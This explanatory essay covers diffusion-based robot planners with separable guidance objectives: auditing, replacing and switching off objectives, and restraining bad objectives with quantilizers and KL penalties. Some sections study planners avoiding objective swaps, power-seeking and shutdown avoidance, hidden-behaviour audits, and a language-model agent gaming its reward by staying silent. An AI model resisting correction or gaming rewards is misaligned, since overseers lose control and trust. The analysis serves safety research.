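The gradient reduced every penalty, so the guidance affects behaviour in the intended direction. But projection worked better than the gradient in three of the five rows, and the comparison has no placebo. The last two rows have opposite targets, so they resemble a test with reversed guidance. The gradient cut the penalty by 39% for the negative target and only 13% for the positive one, so the robot's response depended on the direction of the request as well as its form.

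### Whether a partly readable planner is still better

A defender of separate objectives can accept all these limits and still argue that an end-to-end policy, a single network that turns observations into actions, is harder to audit. It has no guidance file to read or guidance to switch off, so if its robot drives through crowds, nobody can easily tell whether the objective or the learned habits are responsible.

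The reply is strong when the guidance function is a formula, because an auditor can catch a missing term or a wrong sign before the robot runs. AuditBench gives the reply some indirect support. Even the best tool missed the hidden behaviour in 42% of runs, so an objective that nobody has written down can be difficult to find. The benefit is smaller with a value network, but engineers can still compare behaviour with the network on and off.

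The main danger is that people will examine the readable part and neglect the rest. This happened in AuditBench, where some of the AI systems investigating language models received summaries of earlier tests, which focused on a narrow range of scenarios. They succeeded in 30.9% of runs, compared with 35.5% for investigators without the summaries, and they questioned the models about a third as often. Human engineers might not make the same mistake with a planner. None of these studies compares audits of guided planners with audits of end-to-end policies, so the defender's reply remains plausible but untested.

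Engineers may also have good reasons to make the separation less clean by fine-tuning the trajectory model to favour high returns. On a real robot at one metre per second, Huang and colleagues' planner never succeeded before this fine-tuning and always succeeded afterwards. But each round of fine-tuning could substantially change the robot's behaviour with guidance off, even if the guidance file stayed the same, so an auditor would have to collect the unguided samples again.

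## Replacing or removing the objective

An auditor who finds a fault in a guidance function will want to correct it, ideally without retraining anything else. Janner and colleagues showed in 2022 that this can work. Diffuser handled new maze goals and block arrangements without retraining, while implicit Q-learning did much worse in the mazes once the goals changed.

MPPI, the conventional planner with the true maze dynamics, also takes its objective from outside, and its average score rose from 16.2 to 21.5 when the goals varied. So both a weak planner and a strong one handled new goals with a separate objective, while a method that had learned its objective did not. The separate objective probably explains why both planners could handle new goals, and the trajectory model probably explains why the stronger one scored so much higher.

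### Steering a fixed policy with pictures

Later work changes the aims of policies that were not designed to accept a goal. DynaGuide, by Du and Song, starts from a diffusion policy, which generates short series of actions from camera images, and does not change its weights. A second network, the dynamics model, uses the current image and a proposed series of actions to predict a numerical summary of how the scene will look later, often at the end of the task. A published vision network computes the same kind of summary for any photograph, so the program can compare the prediction with photographs.

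The user supplies pictures of wanted outcomes and, optionally, of unwanted ones. The program then scores the proposed actions:

d = log Σᵢ exp(−‖gᵢ⁺ − z‖²/σ) − log Σⱼ exp(−‖gⱼ⁻ − z‖²/σ)

Here z is the predicted summary, g⁺ and g⁻ are the summaries of the wanted and unwanted pictures, and σ controls how quickly the score falls with distance. If there are no unwanted pictures, the program drops the second term. In each denoising round, it shifts the actions in the direction that raises d. Du and Song found that plain distance worked slightly better than the squared distance in the formula.

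The sums matter when the wanted outcomes exclude each other. Suppose one picture shows a pressed button and another shows an open drawer, the squared distance between their summaries is 4, and σ is 1. An outcome that matches the button exactly scores exp(0) + exp(−4), or 1.02, while one halfway between the two scores 2exp(−1), or 0.74. The formula therefore gives a higher score to an outcome that someone asked for. Minimising the total squared distance would instead select the halfway point, whose total is 2 rather than 4. Du and Song report that this version failed.

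In tests on a simulated desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a button and a switch, a robot guided by DynaGuide carried out the requested behaviour in 70% of trials on average. This was 8.7 times as often as without guidance, which implies an unguided rate of about 8%. If the guidance reweighted behaviours exactly, it would have multiplied the requested behaviour's weight relative to the others by about 27.

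Du and Song also trained a policy that takes a picture of the goal as an extra input, so that its own weights determine how it responds to goals. When the test pictures resembled its training pictures, this policy was nearly perfect and did better than DynaGuide. They then used pictures that showed the target object correctly but had the robot and everything else in random positions. The goal-trained policy succeeded less than 10% of the time, and DynaGuide did 5.4 times as well. Training a policy on goals therefore seems to work better than separate guidance only when engineers can foresee the goals.

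DynaGuide usually beat a version that sampled five proposals and kept the best, even though Du and Song used the same dynamics model for both. Lu and colleagues had found that selection worked better than gradient guidance, but they chose from 50 plans. If the requested behaviour makes up 8% of the samples, a batch of five contains it about a third of the time and a batch of 50 about 98% of the time, so batch size may explain part of the disagreement.

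On a real robot, Du and Song steered a publicly available policy that puts a cup on a saucer. With two cups in reach, the robot chose the requested colour in 72.5% of trials. When the requested red cup stood behind a grey one, it found the red cup 80% of the time, although the unguided policy typically takes the nearer cup.

DynaGuide acknowledges that its method makes it hard to specify how the robot should reach an outcome. A picture of an open drawer does not show how fast to pull. The manner still comes mostly from the base policy, so a user who replaces the pictures replaces only part of what determines the behaviour.

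### Rewards and preferences chosen at run time

Huang and colleagues changed the objective of their four-legged robot while it was walking, without retraining the trajectory model. The original recordings included walking at two body heights but no transitions between them. With a learned reward for a lower height, the robot went from 25 cm down to 18 cm. In another test, a swinging 3.8 kg weight struck the robot's trunk. Guidance with a balance reward and constraints raised the success rate at the hardest setting from 60% to 90%.

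Engineers can also keep each objective in a network of its own. Li, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *TORA*, first train one diffusion planner on all the recordings. They then make a copy for each objective, such as speed or saving energy, and fine-tune it on pairs of recorded stretches labelled by which did better on that objective. At run time, the user gives each copy a weight wᵢ, and the program combines their noise predictions:

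ε(τ) = Σ wᵢεᵢ(τ), where the weights add up to one

Suppose the delivery robot's original model gives routes A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Fine-tuning for speed multiplies these by 1, 2 and 8, and fine-tuning for quietness multiplies them by 8, 2 and 1. After rescaling so that each set sums to 1, the fast copy has probabilities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, and the quiet copy has 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. Mixing the two copies equally, by taking the geometric mean of their probabilities and rescaling, gives 0.66, 0.23 and 0.11. Guiding the original model with the average of the two returns gives the same probabilities. The match is exact for finished plans, but combining the copies' predictions at every noise level only approximates this mixture, much as gradient guidance is only approximate.

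Li, Mustafa and colleagues tested 501 weightings on each of four simulated bodies and measured how wide a range of good trade-offs each method covered. Among the methods that train without preference weights, TORA came first on three bodies and almost tied for first on the fourth. It did about as well as a planner trained with those weights, except on one body, where it did slightly worse.

Li, Mustafa and colleagues also used one objective for reward and another for safety costs. They tried various weightings of the two and kept the best one that met the cost limit. TORA then met the limit in all six tasks, as did a competing method that uses reward and cost during training. TORA earned more reward than that method in three tasks and the same in one, but much less in the other two, including 0.16 against 0.60 when a drone had to fly in circles. Choosing weights at run time avoids retraining,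 but someone still has to find safe weights.

### Missing pieces and old habits

A new objective can only produce behaviour that the model can generate. The walking robot had already learned to walk at both heights, and only the transition between them was new. Du and Song tested how few examples of a behaviour are enough by removing most examples of turning on a switch from the base policy's training data. With 1% of them left, guidance still produced the behaviour in 40% of trials.

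Another test used an object that the base policy had never learned to handle. The cup policy was trained only on arranging cups, but the dynamics model had learned from recordings that included computer mice. Guidance towards touching a mouse doubled the number of times the robot touched it, but the robot still chose the mug more often. Replacing the guidance did not remove the preference that the policy had learned from its original task. Similarly, System 2 in the calculation keeps favouring route C after an engineer changes its weights.

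Stronger guidance doesn't reliably solve this. Du and Song found that success rises with the guide scale until the guidance is strong enough to cause instability. A large nudge can move the partly denoised actions away from anything the policy trained on. The policy then gets its next noise prediction wrong, and the errors build up over the remaining rounds. DynaGuide reduces the problem by repeating each round four times.

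Sometimes the model can generate the new behaviour but the sampler seldom finds it. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (Jeon, Min and Park, 2025) used mazes where the planner had to pick up a piece of gold on its way to the goal. The gold was off the shortest path, which the trained model tends to generate, and the best guide scale depended on the gold's distance from that path. When the main goal was fixed, ordinary gradient guidance averaged 6.8, selecting the best of several plans averaged 21.1, and the paper's method averaged 43.7 without retraining the model. That method first generates plans while pushing them apart, then adds some noise back to each and denoises it under guidance.

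So a failed change of objective does not prove that the recordings lacked the necessary behaviour. Some failures come from the new objective rather than from the model's tendency to repeat recorded behaviour. In one block-placing task, the new objective was difficult because it had a broad region of moderate reward and a narrow region of high reward, and most methods got stuck in the broad one. Ordinary guidance scored 31.1 on this task, and Jeon and colleagues' method scored 66.8.

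An old objective can also persist for a time in a stored plan. To save time, Huang and colleagues start each new plan from the previous one. In their tests, the robot could not walk backwards after moving forwards and turning unless the program periodically reset the stored plan. The robot also finishes some old actions before a new plan is ready. Its plans have 11 steps and run at 50 steps per second, so this takes at most about 0.22 seconds. A maze planner that executes a 384-step plan without replanning would go all the way to the old goal.

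### Switching the guidance off

Without the objective, the planner imitates the recordings it was trained on. The block stacker still built towers, and the planners in the table would also keep moving.

| Planner | What an engineer changes to replace the objective | What the planner does without it |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuser in a maze | Goal coordinates | Makes trips like the recorded ones, to no fixed destination |
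| DynaGuide | Pictures of outcomes | Carries out one of the base policy's usual behaviours |
| Four-legged robot | Reward terms and their weights | Walks at the commanded speed |
| TORA | Weights on the fine-tuned copies | Imitates all the recordings, if the engineer restores the original planner |

In TORA, unlike the others, the same networks contain both the objectives and the ability to plan. An engineer can drop one objective by setting its weight to zero, but setting all the weights to zero makes the predicted noise zero too, so the program removes no noise and produces no usable plan. To get an unguided planner, the engineer has to go back to the network from before fine-tuning.

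An engineer could try to stop the robot by writing a guidance function that favours standing still, but whether this works also depends on the recordings. If one plan in 1,000 stands still, that plan needs about 99,000 times the weight of each other plan for the robot to stand still 99% of the time, which corresponds to a return of 11.5. Ending the replanning loop or cutting the power is simpler, provided the robot can stop safely, since a robot that loses power in mid-stride may fall.

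### Whether a planner would resist a swap

A system that pursues an outcome may have an incentive to keep its objective, because a different objective would make that outcome less likely. None of the experiments above tests this, because the experimenters changed the objective themselves and the robots had no opportunity to prevent it.

Under exact guided sampling, the odds of avoiding a swap are

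P(avoid)/P(allow) = [p(avoid)/p(allow)] × [average h when avoiding / average h when allowing]

Suppose a technician in a workshop replaces the guidance function of any delivery robot that passes. Without guidance, the trajectory model's plans pass the workshop 90% of the time and go round it 10% of the time. A robot with the new function would go somewhere else, so the current function gives a plan that passes the workshop a return of 1 and a detour a return of 3. This difference multiplies the odds of a detour by e², or about 7.4, so the robot goes round the workshop 45% of the time.

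This happens only if the model's plans include the effect of the swap. If no recording shows a robot changing destination after a visit to the workshop, the model's plans reach the loading bay whichever route they take. Both routes then have the same return, apart from any difference in travel time, and the robot avoids the workshop only 10% of the time. The result is the same if the plan is too short to include the change of destination.

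Huang and colleagues' robot is far from meeting these conditions. Its plans cover 0.22 seconds, and its observations consist of its rotation, the direction of gravity, the commanded speed, the angles and speeds of its joints, and its last action. A plan in this form can't represent a technician or a guidance file, so guidance can't favour plans that avoid them.

A short plan is less of a safeguard if the guidance function is a critic that predicts reward beyond the end of the plan. A critic trained on recordings in which visits to the workshop led to low returns would give low scores to plans that approach the workshop, even if they end before the swap. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps later counts for 37% of its value. For such a planner, the absence of swaps from the recordings matters more than the length of its plans.

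The trajectory model can also produce resistance by imitation. If the drivers in the recordings never stopped for technicians, the robot may not stop for them either, whatever its objective and even with the guidance switched off.

Broader models would make avoidance more plausible. A model trained on long recordings of workplaces might generate plans that include people, power switches and software updates. If it also learned how robots behave after an update, guidance could favour plans that prevent one, by the same calculation as in the workshop example. Memory would help such a planner recognise a technician it had met before. An ordinary reward for deliveries could be enough to produce this behaviour, even if nobody wrote self-protection into the guidance function.

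### Retargetability and power-seeking

Ease of retargeting is normally an advantage, but it is also a premise in an argument that AI systems would tend to seek power, which here roughly means keeping more options available. Turner (2022) proved that most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation, and argued that an agent would therefore very probably resist correction. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli extended this kind of result to decision-makers that are not optimal.

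One of their examples is a procedure that receives a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B if it is any of the other five. The procedure is retargetable from A to B because replacing 1 with any other number changes its choice from A to B.

The theorem applies the same counting to sets of outcomes. A machine can reach many outcomes if it stays on but only one if it is switched off. Relabelling the outcomes can turn each objective that makes the machine choose to be switched off into several that make it choose an outcome it can reach only by staying on. Most of the objectives related by such relabelling therefore make the machine choose to stay on.

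This requires the larger set of outcomes to be reachable, and the relabelled objectives to be distinct and to count as possible settings. The decision-maker must also respond to the relabelling. Turner and Tadepalli give the counterexample of a "stubborn" procedure that chooses A in every setting.

Whether a guided planner meets the last condition can depend on its trajectory model. Suppose a robot has four possible outcomes: it accepts being switched off, or it carries on in one of three ways. There are four possible guidance functions, each giving a different outcome a weight of 8 and the others a weight of 1. If the trajectory model makes all four outcomes equally likely, three of the four functions make the robot carry on 91% of the time. If instead the model gives accepting a probability of 97% and each of the other outcomes 1%, the robot accepts at least 90% of the time under all four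 functions, so guided sampling with this model and these weights is not retargetable.

A different sampler can make the same planner retargetable. If the program picks the best of 500 unguided plans, more than 99% of batches contain the favoured outcome even when each plan has only a 1% chance of producing it. Most of the objectives then make the robot carry on.

The theorem counts objectives and does not estimate which ones engineers will choose, and someone who writes a delivery cost is not picking at random from all the relabelled versions. Retargeting in the theorem also means comparing what a system would do under different objectives, whereas an engineer needs to change the objective of a system that is already running. A system could be retargetable in the theorem's sense and still prevent an engineer from changing its objective. Conversely, a planner for joint angles is easy to retarget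 in practice, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to avoid being switched off, because shutdown is not among the outcomes it plans for.

### Who controls the objective

If engineers can easily replace an objective, so can anyone else with access to the guidance function. Du and Song did not need help from the people who had trained the cup policy. They normally supplied 20 pictures per task, though on one task a single picture worked about as well. Training each network took one or two days on one graphics card. A manufacturer could make its robots accept only approved guidance functions, but this would not restrict someone who runs a published network on their own machine. Li, Mustafa and colleagues also mention safety risks if people misuse the ability to change preferences.

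*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) reports a case from drug design in which a group reversed the objective of a molecule generator so that it favoured toxic molecules. Nobody made or tested the molecules, and *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* treats the case as evidence of how easily people can redirect such a system, not of how toxic the molecules were.

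### Training the objective into the weights

The separation weakens when engineers train the trajectory model itself to favour an objective. In *Learning Diffusion Planners from World Feedback* (2026), Li, Javanmardi and colleagues fine-tuned diffusion planners for driving, using measured safety, efficiency and comfort as the reward. The improvement was no larger than the variation between training runs, so engineers could give up some of the separation for little benefit. Huang and colleagues' walking robot, however, became much more stable after similar training. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues used a form of LoRA, which stores the changes from fine-tuning in a small set of extra weights. Engineers can restore the separation by removing these weights, as long as they have kept them apart from the original network. If they have merged the two and discarded the original, they can change the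 preference only by retraining the model or by using guidance to counteract the preference.

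## Whether the trained model restrains a bad objective

A trajectory model might limit the harm from a bad objective even if nobody notices the problem. The model assigns a low probability to plans unlike the recordings it was trained on, so these plans tend to stay rare under guidance. If the recorded drivers behaved well, a faulty guidance function might do little damage. The amount of damage depends on how rare harmful plans are in the model and how much extra weight the guidance function can give them.

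### Unrealistic plans and harmful ones

Suppose a program adjusts an image to maximise its score from a network that recognises faces. The result usually doesn't look like a face, because the search reaches images unlike any in the network's training data, where the scores are unreliable. A network that recognises good plans might fail in the same way if a powerful search looked for its highest-scoring plan.

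Some people who expect advanced AI to plan by diffusion reject this comparison. A diffusion model generates images that resemble its training data, and more computing power makes the faces more realistic, not more extreme. Setting the guidance scale too high does produce bizarre images, but engineers can lower it. In a planner, they argue, the same mistake would produce an unrealistic plan, which would fail. They worry more about a capable trajectory model with a weak evaluator. Such a planner might choose a plan that works but has a terrible result, just as an image generator might return a convincing picture of a corpse when the user wanted a happy child. They propose to keep improving the evaluator along with the model and to test the system in simulation.

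Critics reply that the model restrains the planner by favouring typical plans over good ones. This does little harm with faces, since a good picture of a face is also a typical one, but a planner may need to do something new. Critics also doubt that either network is reliable outside the situations it trained on. Engineers can correct a face generator's one mistake in a million afterwards, but a powerful planner's one mistake might be irreversible, so a good average record does not limit the damage. Some things that people might do are also unsafe, such as building an AI with no such restraint.

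The example of a delivery cost with no term for pedestrians supports the worry about weak evaluators, because driving through a crowd is realistic. The claim that unrealistic plans fail harmlessly is less convincing, because a robot carries out the start of a plan before it reaches the impossible part. If a plan has the robot's arm pass through a table, the arm may hit the table.

### Checking whether a plan is possible

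Lu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies*, added SAGE, a separate check for impossible plans, to the planner that did best in the earlier comparison of more than 6,000 models. In that planner, a critic selects among unguided plans. When they raised the batch size to 500 in a maze, the critic could select plans that went through walls. They argue that the critic's two tasks conflict, because finding valuable plans encourages extrapolation beyond the data, while rejecting impossible ones requires staying close to it.

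SAGE gives the job of rejecting impossible plans to two other networks. An encoder turns each state into a numerical summary, and a predictor uses one summary and an action to predict the next. Both learn from the recordings without any reward. A plan's energy is the average prediction error over its first K steps:

E(τ) = (1/K) Σ ‖f(z_k, a_k) − z_{k+1}‖₁

Here z_k is the summary of the plan's state at step k, a_k is the planned action and f is the predictor. High energy means that, judging by the recordings, the planned actions would not lead to the planned states. The program checks the first ten steps of each plan, discards the 20% of plans with the highest energy, and executes the remaining plan with the highest J − 0.1E.

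Lu and colleagues tested whether energy detects impossible steps by shuffling the actions in a short stretch of each recording. Each action was still realistic, but it no longer matched the states around it. A shuffled step had higher energy than an unaltered one about 98% of the time in the walking and kitchen tasks, 99% in the point maze and 94% in the four-legged robot's maze.

The table gives average scores from Lu and colleagues.

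| Tasks | Imitation | Selection by critic | Selection with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking bodies | 31.9 | 82.9 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 40.7 | 81.8 | 85.6 |
| Walking a four-legged robot through a maze | 0.0 | 81.6 | 84.5 |
| Moving a point through a maze | 13.0 | 161.6 | 163.1 |

SAGE raised the average over all 18 tasks from 95.6 to 97.7. The largest gain was in a kitchen task, from 90.0 to 96.6, while the gain in the point maze could be due to chance. SAGE makes a planner more reliable while adding only about 7% to the planning time.

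But a possible plan can still be unacceptable. A plan to drive through a crowded lobby has low energy if the planned wheel movements would take the robot where the plan says. SAGE could even make a bad objective more harmful. Suppose the fastest plan in a batch goes through a wall and the second fastest goes through the crowd. If SAGE makes the planner pass over the first plan, the robot drives through the crowd instead of getting stuck at the wall.

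In *Viability estimation for diffusion-based planning*, Ioannidis proposes a filter that predicts whether a plan will succeed, for example by avoiding falls and collisions with walls. This is closer to testing whether a plan is acceptable, because people care about falls. But the filter would protect pedestrians only if it was trained to count hitting one as a failure.

### Does imitation limit ability?

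The table is evidence against a strong version of the critics' claim that imitation limits ability. In the four-legged robot's maze, imitation scored zero on every task, but a planner trained on the same recordings averaged more than 80. On recordings of a mediocre one-legged hopper, imitation scored 29.0 and the planner with SAGE scored 83.9. Some of this gap is due to a weak imitator, since Li and colleagues' imitator scored 53.3 on similar recordings in their wrong-reward experiments. Planning no longer helped when the hopper's recordings included expert behaviour, with imitation scoring 111.9 and the planner 111.3.

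A planner can therefore do better than its demonstrators by joining pieces of their behaviour and selecting among the results. It still needs those pieces, so a weaker version of the critics' claim holds. *RAD-2* points out that a driving planner trained only by imitation also gets no corrective negative feedback, and adds a discriminator and reinforcement learning.

Defenders of diffusion planning also reply that the model could learn from simulated experience as well as from people. It could then generate plans that no person would think of. But the recorded drivers' good behaviour would no longer be a reason to expect those plans to be safe. If the model learned from its own guided plans, it would also become increasingly biased towards the objective it was supposed to restrain.

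### Sampling from the best fraction of a trusted distribution

A quantilizer limits how far an objective can change behaviour. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor's proposal as an alternative to programs that maximise expected utility. Its example of a dangerous maximiser is a program that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it crashes the market.

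A quantilizer starts from a distribution that people trust, such as a model of careful drivers. It ranks the possible plans by score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and samples from that fraction in the original proportions. If q is 0.1, each plan in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely and every other plan's probability falls to zero.

This gives a limit on expected harm, even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. Let c(τ) be the harm a plan does, which is never negative, and let Q be the quantilizer's distribution. No plan's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q, so:

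1. Q(τ) ≤ p(τ)/q for every plan.
2. Multiplying both sides by c(τ) gives Q(τ)c(τ) ≤ p(τ)c(τ)/q.
3. Adding up over all plans gives E_Q[c] ≤ E_p[c]/q.

If careful drivers cause an average of £1 of damage per trip, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes an average of at most £10. It reaches £10 only if all the damage comes from plans in the top tenth. This limit holds however wrong the score is, because the quantilizer uses only the ranking.

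The same reasoning applies to a planner that picks the best of N unguided plans. The chance that a batch contains a given plan is at most N times that plan's probability, so selection raises expected harm by at most a factor of N. In the lobby example, 0.1% of the plans from the careful drivers' model went through the crowd. The fastest of 50 plans did so 4.9% of the time, close to the 5% maximum for a batch of 50.

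These limits apply to a single choice, but a replanning loop makes many. If a program samples from the top half of the actions at each of 32 steps, the probability of a particular harmful sequence could rise by a factor of 2³², or about 4 billion. Choosing a whole plan once from the top half would at most double that probability, but the robot would then have to carry out the plan without correcting its errors.

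This kind of limit also depends on the trusted distribution. If the recorded drivers were careless, the quantilizer could make their careless actions more likely. A very small q also gives little protection. If q is one in a million, a disaster that the drivers would cause once in a million trips could become certain. *When to use quantilization* argues that quantilizing is worthwhile when some fairly common actions do substantially better than imitation, and that otherwise plain imitation is usually best.

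### Why exponential weights have no such limit

Guided sampling multiplies a plan's probability by its weight divided by the model's average weight:

p̃(τ)/p(τ) = h(τ)/E_p[h]

When h = exp(J), this ratio has no upper limit unless J is bounded. Suppose the model gives a harmful plan a probability of one in a million, and the guidance function mistakenly gives that plan a return 10 higher than every other plan's. The harmful plan's weight is then e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times that of the others, and its guided probability is 0.022/1.022, or about 2.2%. If its return is 20 higher, or if an engineer doubles the guide scale, the probability becomes 99.8%. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would keep the plan's probability at or below one in 10,000 in both cases.

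Keeping the weights within a fixed range restores a limit on how much the objective can raise a plan's probability. If h is always between 1 and 100, no plan's probability can rise by more than a factor of 100, so the one-in-a-million plan stays at or below one in 10,000. The range needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, because if the harmful plan has a weight of 1 and the others have 0.001, its probability can still rise nearly a thousandfold. A cap also prevents the planner from distinguishing between good plans whose weights would exceed it.

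### Staying close to a learned predictor

Another way to restrain an objective is to penalise the planner for departing from trusted behaviour. A common measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖p) = Σ π(τ) log[π(τ)/p(τ)]

The KL divergence of π from the model p is the average evidence, per plan, that the plans come from π and not from p. Guided sampling with h = exp(J) already penalises this divergence, because its distribution p̃ maximises average return minus KL divergence from the model. The penalty can be small even when the risk changes greatly. In the example where the harmful plan reaches a probability of 2.2%, the divergence is only 0.19 nats, although that plan is more than 21,000 times as likely as under the model.

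Developers use a similar penalty when they train language models by reinforcement learning. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that the penalty measures distance from a model that predicts trusted people, not from the people themselves. Suppose careful drivers never drive through a crowd, but a model of them does so once in 1,000 plans. A planner that copies the model receives no penalty, even though its divergence from the drivers is infinite because it sometimes does something they never do.

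Their main theorem concerns an idealised predictor that considers every computable account of how the trusted people behave and gives shorter accounts more weight. For any account of the delivery drivers that fits the recordings, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, such as both lifts failing at once, and then predicts that the drivers will pursue the planner's reward by any means. The recordings contain no such event, so both accounts fit them equally well.

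The twin takes more bits to write down, by at most

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the objective, E is the new event, and d is a small constant. The third term covers the product of the target value v and ξ, the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far. The twin's weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. If Δ is 20 bits, the predictor must give the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of roughly one in a million once the lifts fail. A planner can therefore switch to that behaviour with a total log-probability penalty of about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long the behaviour continues.

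Δ doesn't depend on how well the trusted people behaved. More recordings help only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows extremely slowly. They are most concerned about a system clever enough to get the highest reward by taking control of the reward.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. An agent played a teacher and Mixtral played the student. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies were more positive. The agent was a modified version of Mixtral, and its total divergence from the original over a conversation could not exceed a fixed limit.

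With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies. It used much of its budget early in the conversation, after which staying silent used almost none. With a budget of 10 nats, it managed the same strategy only some of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the agent was silent about as often at 10 nats and more often at 20.

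Another language model rated the original Mixtral's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing. If they are right, the 10-nat agent stayed within its budget for divergence from the model but departed further from real people's behavior.

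The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral is not the idealised predictor, which no computer could run, and the teacher's silence was unhelpful rather than dangerous. The theorem applies even less directly to a planner for joint angles, whose model covers far fewer than all computable behaviours. But a trajectory model can likewise give some probability to plans its demonstrators would never carry out, and guidance can make those plans much more likely.

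A learned predictor can also restrain a system too much. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studies models that predict an average action and how much actions vary around it. In situations far from the demonstrations, the predicted variation can become tiny, which makes the penalty for departing from the average very large. The penalty is the KL divergence, which for two normal distributions with the same variance is the squared difference between their averages divided by twice that variance. If the averages differ by 0.1, reducing the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the penalty from 0.5 to 5,000. So the penalty in unfamiliar situations may have little to do with how dangerous an action is.

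Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious predictor, which keeps several plausible hypotheses about how the trusted people act and assigns each action its lowest probability under any of them. Suppose one hypothesis gives routes A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The predictor then assigns them 0.6, 0.3 and 0. This leaves 0.1 unassigned, so the system asks a person for help 10% of the time. If the true hypothesis is among those it keeps, anything the trusted people would never do has a probability of zero, and no finite guidance weight can raise it.

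The full method would restrain a bad objective better than an ordinary trajectory model does, but nobody can run it yet, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They accept that it would limit what a very capable system could achieve. Engineers might approximate it by training several models and using the lowest probability that any of them assigns to each plan. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this approximation where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.
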